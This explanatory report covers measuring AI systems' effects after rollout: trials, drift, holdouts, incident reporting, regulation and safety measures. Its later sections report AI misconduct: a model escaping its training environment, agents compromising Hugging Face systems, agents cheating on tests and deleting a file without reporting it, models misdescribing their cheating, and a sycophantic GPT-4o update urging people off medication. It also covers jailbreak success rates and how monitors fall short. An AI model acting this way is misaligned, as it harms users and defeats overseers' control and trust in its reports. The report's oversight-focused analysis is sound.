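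| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 17 (alert) | 16 (alert) | 15 (alert) | 14 (alert) |
| B | 20 | 19 | 16 (alert) | 15 (alert) | 14 (alert) |
| C | 20 | 19 | 18 | 15 (alert) | 14 (alert) |
| D | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 14 (alert) |

The ten figures with the alert average 15, and the ten without it average 19. An analyst who stopped there would conclude that the alert prevents four deaths per hundred patients. But most of the figures with the alert come from later quarters, when fewer patients were dying anyway. The fair comparison is between hospitals in the same quarter:

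quarter 2: 17 − 19 = −2

quarter 3: 16 − 18 = −2

quarter 4: 15 − 17 = −2

So the alert prevents two deaths per hundred, and the general improvement prevents the other two. Real results would be less tidy, and the analysis would have to allow for differences between hospitals.

With this design, quarters 1 and 5 alone can't show the alert's effect, because either none or all of the hospitals have the alert in those quarters. As in any staggered rollout, the comparison is temporary, and here it ends after quarter 4. The timetable also gives every hospital the alert even if early results are bad, so the plan should state beforehand what result would stop the next group from starting.

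Randomising whole sites also suits algorithms that allocate something scarce, such as one whose alerts move a nurse from one patient to another. But as Wilder and Zhou point out, this is difficult for an organisation with only one site.

### When the control group uses AI anyway

AI trials also have problems that drug trials mostly avoid. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists many of them and makes 33 recommendations. The list is useful, but according to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the recommendations produces better research.

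One problem is that people in the control group can often open a free chatbot. Suppose that using AI saves 10 minutes per report, and 80% of the staff who get the official tool use it. If nobody in the control group uses AI, the average difference is 8 minutes. If 40% of them use a chatbot that works equally well, it is only

10 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 4 minutes

A trial needs about four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. The guidelines recommend tracking who actually uses AI, for example through activity logs, and restricting access where possible.

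Whether to restrict access depends on the purpose of the trial. A researcher who wants to know how AI affects report writing needs a control group without it. But a manager deciding whether to buy the official tool may care more about the 4 minutes, since staff would keep using their free chatbots if she did not buy it. She might still pay for the tool for a separate reason, to keep confidential information out of those chatbots.

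A similar choice arises when the tool comes with a better screen layout or extra training. The guidelines recommend giving the control group the same screen with the AI features switched off, which isolates the effect of the AI. A buyer who will get the whole package may prefer to test everything together. Either way, the trial should last long enough for the novelty of the tool to wear off.

The vendor may also update the model halfway through the trial. Suppose the old version saves 6 minutes per report and the new one saves 1. If each was used for half the trial, the average saving is 3.5 minutes, which describes neither version and overstates the benefit of the one the buyer would now get. The guidelines recommend fixing the version for the whole trial. This gives a clear result, but the vendor may soon withdraw the version that was tested.

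If the vendor will not freeze the model, researchers can record the date of each update and compare the two groups separately before and after it. Each comparison then uses only part of the data, so the trial has to be larger. Neither approach works if the vendor changes the model without telling anyone, so before the trial begins, the buyer should sign a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of updates.

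## What should be measured after rollout?

A trial tests one version of a system with the staff and patients of one period, and all of these can change after rollout. Any resulting loss of accuracy is called drift. An organisation that doesn't check for it may rely for years on an accuracy figure from the trial that is no longer true.

### Why earlier results go out of date

A well-known medical example is a sepsis model from Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital. The model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended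 range, it flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

That gap appeared when researchers tested the model in a new place, so it doesn't show that accuracy fell over time. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, the share of patients who set off Epic's alert rose from 9% to 21% within weeks when COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, although the model hadn't changed. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but Michigan's hospital turned the alerts off that April because there were too many to be useful.

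Epic revised the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to the health news site STAT. Some newer tools have better evidence. A 2024 study by Boussina and colleagues measured the death rate among sepsis patients at two emergency departments in San Diego and found it was 1.9 percentage points lower with a new model than expected from earlier trends. The study had no comparison hospitals without the model, so something else may have contributed to the difference.

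Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) tested drift directly in a German silver mine. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, they trained models to work out where someone is underground from the magnetic field a smartphone detects. They returned 34 months later to test the models with a newer phone, carried by someone whose walks were not in the training data. Of 299 models trained with the same settings, 95% had a precision of at least 0.39 in the part of the mine that was still accessible, over 16 times what guessing would achieve.

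The models were still useful, but the usual way of testing them would have made them look much better than they were. Researchers often set aside random pieces of the original recordings for testing. In this study, that overstated performance on a 0-to-1 scale by 0.14 compared with a test on a new phone, and by 0.41 compared with a test on a new person. The random pieces overlapped with the training data, so the models had already been trained on much of what they were tested on. A buyer should ask whether a vendor's accuracy figure comes from people and equipment that were absent from training.

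Retraining can fix drift, but it can also produce a bad model. With one of the settings Platte and colleagues tried, repeated training produced some good models and some that did far worse than chance, although their average performance looked fine. A hospital that retrains its model should test the exact version it will use.

Vendors can also change a model for all its users at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default, and the updated model began endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, as Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) recount in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*.

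Even if the model stays the same, people may find new uses for it. Dai and her co-authors cite an analysis of Reddit posts in which descriptions of using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The posts can't show how common such use was, but a test designed around office work would have provided little information about it.

### When success looks like failure

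Accuracy figures become misleading once people act on a system's warnings. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 patients who would all fall ill without early treatment, and staff save 50 of them. The records now show that only 50 of the 100 flagged patients fell ill. The alert's measured precision, meaning the share of flagged patients who fall ill, has dropped from 100% to 50% because the alert worked. In general,

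measured precision = p × (1 − s)

where p is the share of flagged patients who would fall ill without the alert, and s is the share of those whom staff save because of it. Here p is 1 and s is 0.5. A much worse model, with a p of 0.5 and alerts that help nobody, would also have a measured precision of 50%. A manager who looks only at precision cannot tell the two apart.

Retraining on these records makes the problem worse. The new model will estimate a 50% risk for patients with these symptoms, because half of them fell ill in the records. If the hospital sends alerts only when the estimated risk is above 60%, the new model will stop flagging such patients. Staff will then stop treating them early, and all 100 will fall ill. The next model, retrained on those outcomes, will estimate a high risk again, so the hospital could alternate between a model that flags these patients and one that doesn't.

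Developers can try to correct for this by giving the model data on who received early treatment. That works only if staff recorded the treatment and some similar patients went without it. If every flagged patient gets early treatment, the data contain no examples of what happens to flagged patients without it.

### Keeping a small comparison group

A hospital can restore the missing comparison with a holdout, a small random group of patients whose scores the software calculates but does not show to staff. Suppose the software flags 1,000 patients a year, and the hospital withholds the alert for 100 of them at random. If 60 of those 100 fall ill (60%), compared with 360 of the other 900 (40%), the alert prevents about 20 cases per 100 flagged patients, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 30.

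The records of the same 100 patients also show that the model's precision is about 60% when nobody acts on its warnings, and developers can use those records for retraining. But if the estimate is right, about 20 of these patients fell ill because staff did not see the alert.

Randomising only near the threshold can reduce that drawback. If the software normally sends an alert when a patient's score is above 60, a lottery could decide whether to send one for patients who score between 55 and 65. Staff would still see every alert about the patients at highest risk, and would also get alerts about some patients just below the threshold whom the software would not normally flag. The result applies only to borderline patients, but they are the ones affected if the hospital later changes the threshold. The Wisconsin study of dropout warnings also compared cases near a cutoff, but a lottery makes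 such a comparison more trustworthy.

Withholding an alert is unethical if good evidence already shows that the alert prevents deaths or serious injuries and staff have time to respond to every alert. Withholding it is easier to defend, as with a waiting list, if nobody knows whether the alert helps or if nurses can respond to only half of the alerts.

If a holdout would be unethical, the hospital can still randomise patients between the old and new versions of the model whenever the vendor updates it. This shows whether the update is an improvement, though not whether either version is better than no alert.

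A holdout can also exaggerate the benefit of adopting the tool. Staff who are used to alerts may take the absence of one as a sign that a patient is fine, so patients in the holdout may do worse than they would in a hospital that had never had the tool. The comparison would still give a reasonable estimate of what would happen if the hospital switched the alerts off, at least until staff readjusted.

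### How many incidents, out of how many chances?

Regulators and journalists often have only a list of things that went wrong, with no comparison group. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such lists are useful for spotting problems but can't show which system is safer. In its example, American self-driving car companies must report certain crashes to the federal road safety regulator, but the reports do not include how far the cars drove. Some reports are incomplete or unverified, and several may describe the same crash.

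A count needs a denominator, which is the number of opportunities for the event to happen. It also needs a fair comparison, as these invented figures show:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 20 | 5 |
| Miles driven | 10 million | 1 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 5 |
| Crashes per million miles by human drivers on the same roads | 1 | 6 |

Company B had fewer crashes than Company A but more per mile. Ranking them by crashes per mile alone would clearly be unfair to Company B, which drives in a busy city centre and crashes slightly less often than people do there. Company A drives on quiet roads, where it crashes twice as often as people do. Five crashes are too few to be confident about how Company B compares with human drivers.

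For years, companies testing self-driving cars in California reported their test mileage and how often the software disengaged. They chose their own routes and conditions, so a company that tested on difficult streets could look worse than one that avoided them.

Lin and colleagues consider a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver to be better evidence, because it compared crashes per mile with human benchmarks. But even that distance is far too short to say much about deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet were equally dangerous, the chance of its having no deaths over n million miles would be

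e^(−0.012n)

which falls to 5% at about 250 million miles. Until a fleet has driven that far, a record of no deaths is weak evidence that it is safer than people. Waymo's cars have driven much further since that study, but few AI systems have records on this scale.

Waymo's own staff took part in the study, since the company has the most complete mileage data. Lin and colleagues don't think this makes the result invalid, but they want companies to be open about their methods and let outsiders repeat the analysis where possible. They also advise deciding what to log before rollout, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, this means recording how many medical conversations it has, since ten dangerous answers would be alarming out of 1,000 conversations but much less so out of 10 million.

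### Checking every month without false alarms

A hospital with a holdout will want to check the results regularly, but repeated checks make it more likely to find an effect that isn't there. If the alert has no effect and the hospital tests all the data so far each month at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive in 12 months is about 21%.

Medical researchers limit false alarms from repeated testing by using sequential tests, which set the thresholds for stopping in advance. One method uses the same threshold for every test. With 12 tests, a threshold of about 1% keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Another method starts with an extremely strict threshold and relaxes it to about 4% by the final test, so that only a very large difference can end the study early.

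Both methods require a fixed number of tests, but a hospital may use an alert for many years. A method that Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed in the 1940s allows a check after every patient. Suppose 10% of flagged patients normally die, and the hospital wants to know if that has risen to 15%. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it as follows:

after a death: multiply by 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5

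after a survival: multiply by 0.85 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.944

If the true rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944, or almost exactly 1. The score then does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many times the hospital checks. If the rate has risen to 15%, the score will typically reach 20 after about 250 patients.

Such an alarm shows that more patients are dying, but not that the alert is the cause, since a bad flu season could also trigger it. To judge the alert, the hospital needs to apply sequential limits to the difference in death rates between the holdout and the other patients. It may also want different limits for harm and benefit, so that it needs less evidence to suspend an alert than to extend it to more wards.

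### What users can report

All these methods require someone to decide beforehand what to measure. When OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update, it did not identify the problem as serious enough to stop the release, but users noticed it and complained on social media. Dai and colleagues argue that the public should have a permanent way to report bad experiences with a particular AI system, and that whoever collects the reports should look for patterns in them.

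Dai and colleagues' main model is the American system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. A single report can't show that a vaccine caused an illness, so officials look for illnesses that are reported more often than expected. Doctors were the first to notice cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues think breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner.

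The number of reports depends on more than the amount of harm:

reports = people exposed × share harmed × share of those harmed who report it

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users in each of two groups, and one group sends 200 reports of harm while the other sends 100. The first group may suffer twice as much harm, or it may be twice as likely to report it. If neither group is more than twice as likely as the other to report a given harm, the first group's rate of harm is between one and four times the second's. The company could narrow this range by surveying a random sample of users, including those who have never sent a report.

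Social media adds another bias because funny or outrageous failures spread fastest. The GPT-4o problem affected many kinds of users and was easy to show in a screenshot, but an error that affects only people with a rare illness might never attract attention. A formal reporting system would help, though a company that runs its own might ignore inconvenient reports. An outside organisation would have less information about the product and no power to change it.

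### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended in July. Article 72 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits and prioritising emergency calls.

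The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider specifies. A company that describes its product as a tool for identifying patients at risk of sepsis can therefore report how well the tool identifies them without finding out whether fewer patients die. The monitoring duty also excludes sensitive operational data held by police forces, so a company that sells risk scores to the police may learn little about what happens when officers use them.

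The EU AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, policing and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Both dates were postponed, partly because technical standards were not ready, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

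The amendments did not postpone Article 72 itself. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists the article's monitoring duties as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. But this monitoring is mainly meant to check that systems meet requirements that do not apply yet, so it will probably have little effect until they do. The European Commission must now publish guidance, including a template for monitoring plans, by 2 September 2027. It no longer has to issue a binding template.

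Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. The usual deadline is 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days for a death. Until it has told the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could make the cause harder to investigate. Providers only have to report an incident if there is at least a reasonable likelihood that the AI system caused the harm, so they would rarely have to report diffuse harm, such as the slower emergency responses linked to Chicago's gunfire sensors.

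American rules for medical devices have a similar limitation. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, usually within 30 days. If a sepsis alert gradually stops working, doctors may not realise that a better alert would have saved a particular patient. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect drift, but the request created no new duties.

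The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on what is still unknown. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six areas:

- whether the system still works as intended
- whether the service is reliable
- how people interact with it
- whether it is secure
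- whether it complies with the law
- whether it has wider effects on people's lives

Workshop participants said it is often unclear what to monitor, and that records of AI incidents depend too much on news coverage. They also wanted more guidance on methods, including field studies. Rao and colleagues set no requirements, but memorandum M-25-21 requires American federal agencies to monitor their high-impact AI.

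None of the rules or guidance in the table requires a comparison with people or places outside the system.

| Source | Status | What it covers | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Binding, but the main requirements it is meant to check start later | Performance throughout the system's lifetime | Only if the provider's stated purpose includes an effect |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Binding for high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Individual cases of harm, without a denominator |
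| FDA incident reports | Binding | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Individual cases of harm, without a denominator |
| FDA request for comments | Consultation | Performance in real use, including drift | None required |
| NIST | Research report | Six areas of monitoring, including effects on people | None required |

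## Can AI safety measures be shown to work?

Developers add many safety measures to AI systems, such as a filter that blocks questions about chemical weapons, or a monitor that watches an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself). Each measure is an intervention, like a patrol meant to prevent burglaries. It has a claimed effect and downsides, and its value depends on how much harm would have happened without it.

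Evidence about a safety measure can be a count of activity, such as the number of accounts a company has banned, or a test result, such as the share of trial attacks a filter stops. Estimates of the harm prevented would be the most useful evidence, but very little of what developers and outside evaluators published in 2025 and 2026 includes them.

### Filters against misuse

Suppose people have 10 million exchanges with a chatbot, and 100 of these are attempts to get seriously harmful help. A filter detects 99% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones:

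harmful exchanges caught = 0.99 × 100 = 99

harmless exchanges flagged = 0.005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 50,000

Only about one flag in 500 is correct, even though the filter sounds extremely accurate. If staff spend two minutes on each flag, the review takes nearly 1,700 hours. Running a slower, more careful automatic check on only the flagged exchanges would reduce this work. If that check keeps 95% of the harmful exchanges and clears 99% of the harmless ones, 94 harmful and 500 harmless exchanges remain, and about one flag in six is correct.

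The false alarm rate therefore matters a great deal, and it has fallen. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested filters that Anthropic had trained to block dangerous questions and answers. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. A later version blocked about 0.05% (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). In the example above, that rate would reduce the false alarms from 50,000 to 5,000.

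Outside testers have measured how often attacks on current models succeed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, puts the chance that a single attack succeeds against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%.

The success rate per attempt can make a safeguard look stronger than it is against a determined person. In Gray Swan's public competitions, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 26% of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once. However, a company can ban a real user who keeps trying.

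A test also shows only how a filter performs when it is running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. As a result, Anthropic's risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons got worse, but did not rise above "low". If a filter detects 99% of the harmful exchanges it screens but screens only 80% of them, it catches about 79% of all harmful exchanges. Developers can check for such gaps by regularly sending known test requests through the live service.

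Even perfect information about detection would not show how much harm a filter prevents:

harm prevented = harmful requests blocked × chance that each would have led to harm × share of people who don't find the same help elsewhere

Suppose 1% of the 99 blocked requests would have led to harm, and half the people give up when the filter blocks them. The filter then prevents about 0.5 harmful events per 10 million exchanges. That might be well worth it if the event is a poisoning that kills hundreds of people, but the 1% and the half are guesses, and tests of the filter don't measure either.

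Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model instead of filtering requests. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company left material on cyberattacks out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The approach makes sense for a model that anyone can download, because Moonshot cannot run a filter on other people's computers.

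If the two scores come from otherwise identical models, the comparison isolates the effect of the removal, which is modest. The model kept about nine-tenths of its score, and its predecessor had scored only 33%. The removal may also have made the model less useful to people who defend computer networks, since they need many of the same skills. It is not known whether the removal prevented any attacks.

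### Users in distress and users under age

Harm to users themselves is more common than a chemical attack, so it should be easier to study. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI revised its model with advice from more than 170 clinicians. In the company's automated test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new model's answers met its standards, up from 77%. Clinicians who graded answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so there is some doubt about what a good answer is. The models have changed since then, but the larger limitation is that the test graded answers without following up with users. An answer that scores higher might lead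 someone to call a friend, or it might sound impersonal and make them close the app.

A randomised trial could show which response leads more users to seek help. The company could choose two responses that clinicians consider acceptable, so that nobody goes without help, and assign users to one or the other at random. A week later, it could ask them whether they had contacted a friend, a doctor or a helpline. If 10% do so after one response and 12% after the other, a trial with about 3,800 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The people in the worst state might be the least likely to answer the survey, so researchers would have to compare how many people replied in each group.

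Gray Swan also tests for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, and for manipulative design. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a Google model from November 2026, scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for manipulative design, where lower is better. Sycophancy can be dangerous, as it was in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. But even a low score measures only test performance, not how many people a model has kept from harm.

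Some services estimate users' ages so that they can give teenagers a more restricted version. Suppose 10% of users are under 18, and the software identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. Among 1,000 users, it correctly restricts 90 teenagers, wrongly restricts 45 adults and misses 10 teenagers. Two-thirds of its flags are correct, compared with one in 500 for the weapons filter, because teenagers are far more common than people seeking chemical weapons. Still, the 45 adults may have to give up some privacy by sending the company a selfie or an identity document to get full access.

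Testing whether the restrictions help teenagers would take a separate study. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. Researchers could survey users just under and just over 18 about their sleep, mood and self-harm, and look for a jump at the cutoff, as Perdomo and colleagues did with Wisconsin's dropout warnings. They would have to allow for other things that change at 18, such as leaving school. They would also need to find the teenagers who had lied about their age or moved to another chatbot, since a restriction doesn't protect teenagers if it only moves them elsewhere.

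### Monitoring of AI agents

In September 2026 an OpenAI research model reached the outside world from a training environment that was supposed to be closed. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

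This monitor would have scored well on a test of detection alone, but, like a sepsis alert, it prevents harm only if its warnings lead to action in time.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models while it fixed the problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is a big improvement on two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds exclude any delay before the order is given. In September, up to 18 minutes passed before a person acknowledged the alert. A more informative test would be an unannounced drill that measures the time from an agent's first forbidden action to its last.

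OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods, because it had taken actions its users did not want. Engineers then built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. To estimate the monitor's effect, they returned the model to a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

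The replay is a reasonable attempt at a counterfactual, but OpenAI gives no counts, and it had already used such incidents to design its new tests and safeguards. The replay may therefore overstate how well the monitor handles new kinds of misbehaviour, much as Platte and colleagues' models looked better on recordings that overlapped with their training data. The model also does not always repeat an action, so some of the misbehaviour might not have recurred even without the monitor. A fairer test would replay each situation several times both with and without the monitor, and include incidents that the monitor's designers had not seen.

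OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several ways the company evaluates its monitoring, including recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and attacks by testers. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system and found new weaknesses. METR (2026) describes a similar exercise at Anthropic that also found weaknesses, but concluded that current models would find it very hard to exploit them. Such exercises are valuable because they reveal problems that a company can fix, but they don't show how often real agents misbehave or how much damage the monitoring has averted.

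It would help to know how often agents need stopping. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test for cheating, which gives each model 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. In the December 2026 results, cheating ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

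A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but not for the gap between either of them and Grok 4.7. A buyer can use the results to avoid the worst models, but can learn little from them about which of the two best will behave better in an office.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a harder time measuring cheating, because it relied on an AI monitor to find it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat on some cybersecurity tests. Asking the models about it afterwards was unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. If a monitor finds cheating in 8% of runs and catches 80% of known examples,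 the true rate is about

0.08 ÷ 0.8 = 10%

if there are no false alarms. But known examples are ones that people managed to spot, so the monitor probably catches a smaller share of the cheating that nobody has spotted, and the true rate would then be higher than 10%.

Monitoring also requires about 20% more computing power during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A company might reasonably accept that increase to supervise an agent that could break into other people's computers, but not one that formats spreadsheets.

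### Release reviews, audits and state laws

Companies also have rules about when to release a model or stop training it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has since been revising, prohibits releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can accept or reject.

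It is easy to see when such rules are applied but hard to tell what they achieve. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models meant for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. The September escape happened about a month later. The August changes were therefore not sufficient, though they may have prevented other escapes. With one company and no comparison group, the number of pauses measures how often OpenAI acted, not whether the pauses worked.

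Audits bring in outside reviewers. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models, and METR has reviewed several sections of them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

The August report gave a similar reassurance about AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private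 version, the company thought it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that the review may have influenced the announcement, but the company could have been planning it anyway.

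How much an audit can find depends on the auditors' access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's account of much of the evidence, though this is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

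State laws are making some of these practices compulsory. The table draws on summaries by the trade publication The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Takes effect | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
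| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

The duties in the table will produce documents and incident reports, but none requires a company to show that its safeguards reduce harm. Companies have begun to adapt to these duties. In May, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

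There is good evidence from pollution regulation that audits can reduce harm if the auditors are independent. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a randomised trial with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. For half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and re-checked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. Checking an AI company's safeguards is much harder than measuring pollution, but its auditors could also be tempted to please their client.

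Nobody will be able to run such a trial on Illinois's audits. Only a few companies are large enough to be covered, they will all start at the same time, and people in other states use the same models. Regulators could still find out how thorough the audits are by having two teams examine the same company separately. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults there are:

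estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. If some faults are hard for anyone to find, the number remaining will be higher.

### Why a clean record proves so little

A company might reply that its safeguards must work because nothing terrible has happened. The reasoning is the same as for deaths in driverless cars. If p is the chance of serious harm in a single use, the highest p compatible with n clean uses, at 95% confidence, is the one that gives such a record a 5% chance:

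(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the statistical rule of three, a company needs 30 million uses without serious harm to show that the rate of such harm is below one in ten million. If it would notice only one serious harm in ten, it needs 300 million uses with none noticed. It also needs future uses to resemble past ones, which is doubtful when models improve and attackers learn. A company that checks its record every month needs the stricter limits of a sequential test.

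A popular service can reach 30 million uses quickly, but the rate of harm it has shown by then may still be too high. At a billion exchanges a day, one harm in ten million exchanges is 100 harms a day.

A clean record also cannot show that the safeguard prevented harm, because there might have been none without it. Suppose serious harm normally follows one use in ten million and a safeguard halves that rate. By the same calculation as for the policing trials, a randomised comparison would need about 47 harms in the group without the safeguard to have 80% power, which means 470 million uses in each group. The company would also have to withhold the safeguard from one group while people were harmed, which no company should do if it thinks the safeguard might work.

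### What can stand in for a harm that has not happened

Researchers can measure an intermediate outcome, which is a step on the way to the harm. Someone who wants to poison people has to find instructions, obtain materials and make something that works. People complete a harmless version of one of these steps far more often than anyone carries out a poisoning, so a study of ordinary size can measure how many do.

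*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet with or without AI models, and gave them laboratory tasks related to producing viruses. About 5% of the AI group (roughly four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the internet-only group (roughly five people). With so few completions, the trial had little power to detect a difference in completion rates. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

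In an earlier and more alarming Anthropic test, people who used Claude Opus 4 to write plans for acquiring biological weapons scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. Writing a good plan may be much easier than getting a result in the laboratory. But both studies used models from 2025, so the laboratory study provides no reassurance about the far more capable models of late 2026.

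To test a safeguard this way, researchers need three groups. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a harmless stand-in task with the internet alone, 20% with an unprotected model and 12% with a protected one. The safeguard removes 8 of the 10 percentage points that the model added. If only 11% succeed with the unprotected model, the model adds just 1 point, so the safeguard can prevent very little, however many requests it blocks.

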